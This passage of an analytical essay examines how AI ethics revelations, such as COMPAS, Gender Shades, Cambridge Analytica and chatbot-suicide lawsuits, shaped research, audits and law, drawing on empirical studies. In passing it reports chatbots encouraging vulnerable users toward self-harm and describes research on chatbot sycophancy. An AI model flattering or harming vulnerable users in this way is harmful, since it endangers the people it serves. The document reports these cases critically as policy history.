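The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher approach to enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission. More inspections could expose employers that ignore the audit law, but would do less about those that have used its narrow definition to exempt themselves.

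The New York scheme gives outsiders much less power than Buolamwini and Gebru had when they audited face analysis software. Hiring tools run inside an employer's systems, so the public depends on an audit that the employer commissions. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to withhold it, since a rejected candidate could use the audit in a discrimination suit.

### Researchers: impact statements, ethics flags and grant money

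Conferences have some power over AI researchers, who need them to publish their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. It replaced the statements with a checklist the next year. Carolyn Ashurst, Priyanka Nanayakkara and other researchers who analysed the 2020 statements found that authors varied in how much they discussed harms. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, so the statements are poor evidence of whether the requirement changed what anyone studied.

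NeurIPS also introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and tests whether such reviews have lasting effects. It studies ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR publishes its reviews and all submissions, including rejected ones, so outsiders can check what authors did afterwards.

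Nishi and colleagues found ethics flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 and compared each with the original on the point the reviewer had raised.

In 217 cases (49 percent), they saw no change related to the concern. In another 153 (34 percent), the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. The authors had changed their methods or procedures in only the remaining 76 (17 percent). Some had removed identifying information, obtained consent or added safety tests.

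To find out why, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then withdrew the concessions once the conference had rejected the paper. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference would choose new reviewers, who might never learn of it.

The 17 percent figure is an uncertain measure of the flags' influence. It may be too high, because comparing two versions of a paper does not show why the authors changed it. It may also be too low, because researchers who abandoned a project after a flag would have left no later version, and Nishi and colleagues found none for about three quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers. The figure also excludes papers that ICLR accepted, although their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers.

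A change of wording can also be a complete answer, as when a reviewer asks whether participants gave consent and the authors add a sentence confirming that they did. Nishi and colleagues classed six of the 25 cases they read closely as practices the authors already followed. Even with these qualifications, the study is the best evidence available on ethics flags, because it is based on what authors did rather than what they said they would do.

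Stanford University tried to intervene earlier, with grant money as the incentive. University review boards protect people who take part in experiments, but under American rules, they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of the knowledge gained. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a new panel, the Ethics and Society Review, that covers effects on society. A Stanford institute that funds AI research pays out a grant only after applicants complete this review.

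Applicants explain the main risks of their project and how they will reduce them. Professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science then comment and can ask for changes. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a program that helps universities prevent students from dropping out. It might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. Before collecting any data, the applicants could bring in an expert on inclusive education and plan to test the program on different groups of students.

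The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It did at least one more round of review with the applicants for all six large projects and about ten of the 35 smaller ones. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, meaning that others could use the research to cause harm. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

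These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who wanted money from the institute and had a reason to be polite about its requirements. At least the evaluation interviews were conducted by researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a redesigned experiment to a small adjustment. Bernstein and colleagues helped design the review they evaluated, and they had no comparison group of projects funded without it.

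### Which mechanisms changed behaviour

The evidence is strongest for public audits that name companies, because Raji and Buolamwini measured the products' errors before and after an audit. The evidence for internal testing is weaker. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool, Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model and Google turned down a lending project, but nobody knows how many harmful systems passed similar checks. The evidence for Stanford's review is weaker still, since it consists mostly of the researchers' own reports. Codes of ethics that nobody enforces seem to have little or no effect, although the experiment on developers was too small to rule out a modest one.

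Mittelstadt's emphasis on accountability fits most of these results, but a penalty alone is not enough. New York's law provides for fines and ICLR can reject papers, yet both seem to have changed little because people could avoid them. Employers could decide that the law did not apply to their tools, and researchers could take a rejected paper to another conference. Stanford's applicants could look for funding elsewhere, but they could not get the institute's money without completing the review. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named could not withdraw from the audit.

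Timing probably matters as well, because a research plan is much easier to change before anyone has collected data. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an ethics review at that stage. They also want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags, which would make it harder to escape a concern by resubmitting.

Stanford's 58 percent and ICLR's 17 percent do not show that early review works three times as well, because the first is the share of researchers who reported an influence and the second is the share of papers with a visible change. A funder could make a fair comparison by assigning early review to a random half of its successful applicants, then having people who do not know which projects were reviewed examine all the finished work.

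## Comparing the cases: did revelations set the agenda?

In the usual account of ethical AI's origins, people disclosed harm, and researchers, companies and lawmakers acted in response. The table compares seven prominent revelations.

| Revelation | Who disclosed it, with what evidence | Reply of the accused | Changes in research or products | Changes in law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS risk scores, 2016 | Journalists, with error rates from public records | Northpointe defended its own standard of fairness | Fairness theorems and a shared data set; courts kept the scores | Wisconsin's highest court required warnings |
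| Face analysis, 2018 | Two researchers, with an audit of products on sale | IBM and Microsoft updated their software; Amazon disputed a later audit | Much lower error rates within months | City bans on face recognition; limits in the EU's AI Act |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | A former employee and newspapers, with internal documents | Facebook apologised, but said an app developer had broken its rules | Facebook gave apps, and also researchers, less access to data | A $5 billion fine; momentum for privacy laws |
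| Project Maven, 2018 | Employees and journalists, with internal messages | Google called the work non-offensive, then gave up the contract | Google published principles; Palantir took over | None |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2018–2020 | Parents, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry, with official files | The tax authority denied selecting parents by nationality; the cabinet later resigned | The tax authority stopped using its model | Probably the EU's duty to assess effects on rights, now postponed |
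| Chatbots and suicide, from 2024 | Bereaved parents, with chat logs | Companies denied liability and added safeguards | Parental controls and limits for minors | New York and California laws within 14 months |
| Grok's sexual images, 2025–2026 | Victims, campaigners and reporters, with public posts | Musk blamed users; X restricted image editing | Partial blocks on editing pictures of real people | A British offence and an EU ban within a year |

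All seven cases in the table are famous, so it leaves out revelations that nobody followed up. The table can suggest why some revelations led to binding rules, but it can't prove why.

### Which revelations led to binding rules

Better evidence did not produce faster laws. ProPublica published error rates for thousands of defendants, along with the data, and courts went on using risk scores. The parents who sued chatbot companies had much weaker evidence of causation, but new laws followed within about a year.

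Agreement about what was wrong seems to have mattered more. Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, or a program that makes fake nude images of strangers. Northpointe, by contrast, could defend its risk scores by citing a respectable definition of fairness that they roughly met. A legislator who wanted to ban unfair risk scores would first have had to choose between definitions of fairness that cannot all be met at once.

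Who used the system also mattered. Courts used COMPAS, the armed forces used Maven and a tax authority used the Dutch model. Governments have been slower to restrict themselves than to restrict companies that sell to the public. For example, a single EU amendment banned certain image generators but postponed the duties for benefits systems. The city bans on face recognition are an exception, but they were local and backed by an organised campaign.

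Finally, some lawmakers already had legislation passed or under way. Britain had passed its offence six months before the Grok affair, and the EU was already amending the AI Act. Prospect magazine recounts a similar case from American banking, described by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee. In April 2010, senators at a hearing confronted Goldman Sachs managers with embarrassing emails while a minority was blocking a vote on financial reform. The resistance collapsed almost overnight, and the reform became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee say that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's content, but opposing it had become more politically damaging. A California senator introduced the chatbot bill only after Megan Garcia had sued, so having a bill ready helps but is not essential.

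### Public opinion and Cambridge Analytica

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden and usually harmful event that draws attention to a problem and opens a chance for policy change. Thomas Birkland, who mostly studied disasters, added in 1998 that the harm must be concentrated in one place or community, and that policymakers and the public must learn of it at the same time. AI cases often fail the last condition. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face searches long before the public did, and Dutch officials had years of warnings. The harm also tends to build up slowly, and only its disclosure is sudden. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops Birkland's two extra conditions so that the term covers corporate scandals, and then tests how one such scandal affects public opinion.

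Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but Facebook then also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the data covered up to 87 million people. The company wanted to use the data to predict people's personalities and aim political advertisements at them. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, took the story to the Observer and the New York Times, which published it in March 2018. Nobody has shown that the advertisements changed the election result, and the clearer wrong was that millions of people had lost control of their data without knowing it.

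The scandal came too late to explain Europe's main privacy law, which the EU had adopted in 2016. California passed its own privacy law three months after the story broke, but campaigners had begun collecting support for one in 2017. As in the banking case, the scandal helped a proposal that already existed.

Culpepper and colleagues surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in 2023. They first recorded everyone's views, then invited people to a second survey ten days later. In that survey, they randomly assigned each person to read either a realistic news article about Cambridge Analytica or a neutral one about a retailer such as Office Depot. Participants then used a five-point scale to rate four statements about regulating technology companies, including one that government should prevent these companies from profiting from people's private information.

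The scandal article raised support for regulation in all four countries. The increase was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain, and these were the only two countries that differed significantly from each other. The article also raised the personal importance of the issue by 0.44 points on average. People also became more willing to sign petitions, protest or contact a politician about technology companies, though the increase was not statistically significant in France or Britain.

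The effect did not depend significantly on people's politics. Between the surveys, strong support for regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, and from 53 to 63 percent among progressives who read it. A politician seeking a majority across party lines would notice a change of that size.

Anger seems to account for nearly all of the effect. Reading about the scandal raised anger by 1.576 points, and each additional point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives

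1.576 × 0.144 ≈ 0.23 points

which is more than 99 percent of the average effect, according to Culpepper and colleagues. But they randomly assigned the articles, not the anger. People who got angrier may have differed in other ways that also made them favour regulation, so the 99 percent is less certain than the total effect.

The experiment shows that a scandal can increase demand for regulation, but the scandal did not create that demand, since people in all four countries leaned towards regulation before they read anything. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers as much as the original misuse of data. The experiment compared the scandal with news about office supplies, and a dry report on the same privacy problem might have had some of the same effect.

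### What American policymakers wrote about

Public opinion matters for the origin story only if policymakers respond to it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from the same period. He used keywords to identify tweets about innovation, ethics or international competition.

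Members of Congress posted an average of 6.66 tweets about AI per week. When public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, they posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22.4 percent. The increase was 20.2 percent for tweets about innovation and 13.1 percent for tweets about ethics, but the increase for ethics was not statistically significant. Schiff therefore finds no sign that the public had a special influence on ethical questions.

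That result is weaker than it sounds. Congress posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of the public, and many of them probably work in technology. Only 5 to 8 percent of their tweets were about ethics.

Meanwhile, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. Something other than #AI users must have drawn lawmakers' attention to the subject. The 2019 face recognition hearings are an obvious candidate, but Schiff did not include focusing events in his models, so he could not test this.

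In an earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) looked for such events directly in 63 documents that the US government had selected for its AI website, about 2,300 pages of strategies, reports and principles from 2016 to 2020. He labelled every paragraph that mentioned a focusing event. After weighting each document equally, he found that nearly 96 percent of these mentions were of economic, technical or geopolitical events. Forty documents cited such an event, while only 10 cited a scandal, disaster or protest. He was surprised to find so little about biased face recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software or crashes of self-driving cars.

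Schiff defined focusing events much more broadly than Birkland did, including technical advances, experts' warnings and a computer's victories at games such as Go. If he had counted only harmful events, the 96 percent would have been lower. The figure of 10 documents out of 63 does not have this problem, though it still depends on the judgement of the one person who did all the coding. Most of the documents came from government agencies, which may have less reason than legislators to discuss scandals.

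An event can influence a document that does not mention it. Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics at some point and 41 mentioned fairness or bias. The Defense Department, which had lost Google's help on Maven after Google employees protested, was among the agencies that wrote most seriously about ethics. The protest may have contributed to that, but Schiff's method could not detect such an influence. Attention to ethics was often shallow, however. Fairness, inequality, human rights and similar concerns made up about 16 percent of the problems mentioned, and the most common problem was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

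Stix and Maas (2021) take the opposite view in *Bridging the Gap*, writing that high-profile incidents of discrimination, secrecy or surveillance "have driven policy shifts". Stix was coordinating the European expert group for the Commission at the time, so she had seen policymaking from the inside. But the claim is an aside in a paper about something else, and they support it with three examples rather than a count: the opposition to a discriminatory algorithm in the British visa system, an Illinois law on AI in job interviews, and a California law that makes bots identify themselves.

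The British example is the strongest, because the Home Office stopped using the visa algorithm in 2020 after campaigners took it to court. Stix and Maas do not say which incident led to the Illinois law. Their view is still compatible with Schiff's counts, because a scandal can lead to a narrow rule about one kind of system without being mentioned in a national AI strategy, which is mostly about research money and skilled workers.

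### What researchers worked on

The two main ethics conferences grew quickly, but so did AI research as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from seven general conferences on machine learning and language and three on ethics, including FAccT and AIES. The safety papers in the table deal with highly capable systems, such as how to understand them, control them or prevent their misuse.

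| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers at the ten conferences | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| FAccT | 70 | 206 | 2.9 times |
| AIES | 68 | 238 | 3.5 times |
| Papers on ethics, all conferences | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Papers on safety, all conferences | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |

FAccT grew exactly as fast as the conferences combined. If ethics had kept its 2020 share of all papers, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025. There were 1,213, so roughly two thirds of the increase since 2020 reflects the general growth of AI research.

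Silva's data start after the COMPAS and *Gender Shades* revelations. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) starts earlier, covering about 102,000 technical papers from 2014 to 2024. The main research question concerned society in 12 percent of them, and the share of societal content fluctuated without a clear trend. This is evidence against the idea that the scandals of 2016 to 2018 turned AI researchers towards social questions in general. But the societal category also includes work on software that helps doctors or detects hate speech, so research on bias could have grown while other subjects in the category shrank.

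The share of societal content written by teams of only computer scientists and engineers also rose, from 49 percent in 2014 to 71 percent in 2024, according to Markus and colleagues.

The topics fit the revelations better than the totals do. In Silva's classification, 42 percent of ethics papers dealt mainly with fairness and discrimination, the subjects of "Machine Bias" and *Gender Shades*. Another 23 percent, or 976 papers, dealt with privacy and surveillance, but only 27 of these were about surveillance and policing, and the rest were about privacy. Only 25 ethics papers were mainly about AI in the public sector, where the COMPAS and Dutch cases took place. The model gave each paper one main topic, so some papers on fairness will have dealt with courts or police too. Even so, researchers seem to have studied the mathematical problem raised by the scandals far more often than they studied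 the institutions involved.

#### Ethics and safety

The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers after ChatGPT appeared but before Garcia sued Character.AI. Safety therefore became a large research subject without a comparable scandal, mainly because of more capable models and predicted dangers.

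The AI ethics and safety communities work largely separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined every FAccT and AIES paper from 2018 to mid-2025 and about as many safety papers. They found that 95.4 percent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Face recognition and racial disparity appeared almost only in the ethics papers, which concentrated on injustice and harms that had already happened. The safety papers were mostly about risks from capabilities AI systems might develop.

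Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the two are less separate than they appear from collaborations alone.

Roytburg and Miller describe criticisms of both fields. Critics of safety research say that it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming to disasters that may never happen. Critics of ethics research say that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The first criticism implies that research should follow revelations. Chatbots are a difficult case for that view, because safety researchers were studying sycophancy before the lawsuits showed what it might do to vulnerable users. On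 the other hand, only 11 percent of the safety papers in Silva's study mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Part of that difference comes from Silva's definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics.

OpenAI's website shows the same shift in vocabulary. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 of its articles, published between 2015 and mid-2025, and found "ethics" or a related word in 16. In 2024 such words occurred seven times, while "safe" and "safety" occurred 687 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new compliance officer and gave the title of his previous job at Uber.

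Wilfley and colleagues connect this pattern with ethics washing, but the counts alone don't establish that. "Safe" is a common word, and OpenAI uses it for child protection as well as for catastrophic risks. A company can also deal with discrimination without calling it ethics. Still, the choice of words may affect which experts a company thinks it needs. And someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT treats Black job applicants fairly will find little under "safety" in the research that Silva counted.

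### Which harms get noticed

Discovering a harm is evidently not enough to put it on the agenda. Some of the best-known revelations repeated earlier findings that had attracted little attention, such as Whiteacre's on risk scores and Klare and colleagues' on face recognition. In December 2015, more than two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Guardian reported that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using Facebook data from the company.

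A revelation is more likely to shape the agenda if it comes with a good story. "Machine Bias" began with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle, and Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted and had a previous conviction for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden the higher risk. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft, and Borden had no new charges. One pair of cases proves nothing about a scoring program, but it made the statistics that followed easy to understand. Sympathy for the victims also matters, as it did when schoolgirls asked Congress to act on deepfakes.

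Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles about AI were mainly about business and technology. The articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) judged press coverage of AI ethics to be fairly realistic but shallow. Readers of the five newspapers would have come across individual scandals as exceptions to mostly favourable coverage.

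Since 2020 the AI Incident Database, which began under the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit alliance, has collected reports of harm from the news and other public sources. Schiff found hardly any trace of it in the US documents, most of which are older. Such a database is useful to a developer who wants to avoid repeating a known mistake. It is much less useful for measuring how common harm is, because the number of recorded incidents is roughly

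recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × chance that somebody reports the harm

A rising count of recorded incidents can reflect more press interest rather than more harm. Suppose a system harms one person in every 10,000 uses and reporters learn of one case in 100. A million uses will harm 100 people and add one incident to the database. If use then doubles, harm per use halves and reporters learn of three cases in 100, the database will show three incidents, although the number of people harmed is still 100.

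Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be reported than others. Grok published its pictures where anyone could see them, and a man who is wrongly arrested knows something has gone wrong, but a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software was involved. An agenda based on recorded incidents will therefore favour harms that victims can see.

### Growth, money and geopolitics

The commercial growth of AI is the simplest alternative to the origin story. It explains the amount of ethics research well, since most of the increase since 2020 kept pace with AI research in general. It explains the content less well, because growth alone gives no reason for fairness to take up so much more of the field than, for example, the working conditions of people who label data, which were the main subject of at most 58 of Silva's 4,226 ethics papers. Revelations of harm are one possible reason,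 and another is that engineers can express fairness in mathematics, as Hagendorff points out.

Funding also influenced what researchers could do. In January 2017 a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as its main partners. *Gender Shades* came from the Media Lab and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* from the Berkman Klein Center. Safety research has had different supporters. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats the survival of humanity as a priority. Funding is not a fully separate explanation from revelations, because revelations may also have influenced donors, who announced the 2017 fund eight months after "Machine Bias" was published.

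At least up to 2020, geopolitics was less dominant in the United States than its prominence today might suggest. Schiff found competition with other countries in 37 of the 63 documents, but it was the leading theme in only four, compared with 12 for ethics and 40 for innovation. The share of congressional AI tweets about international competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter between 2017 and 2019, but remained below the share about ethics.

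Ethical motives often became part of economic ones. In a 2020 document, the Department of Commerce warned that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". Scandals could have contributed to such suspicions, and so have reached the official agenda as a threat to sales. An agency that worries about adoption may be satisfied once the public is less suspicious, without finding out whether systems have become fairer. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, gave its own reputation as one reason to build public trust in AI.
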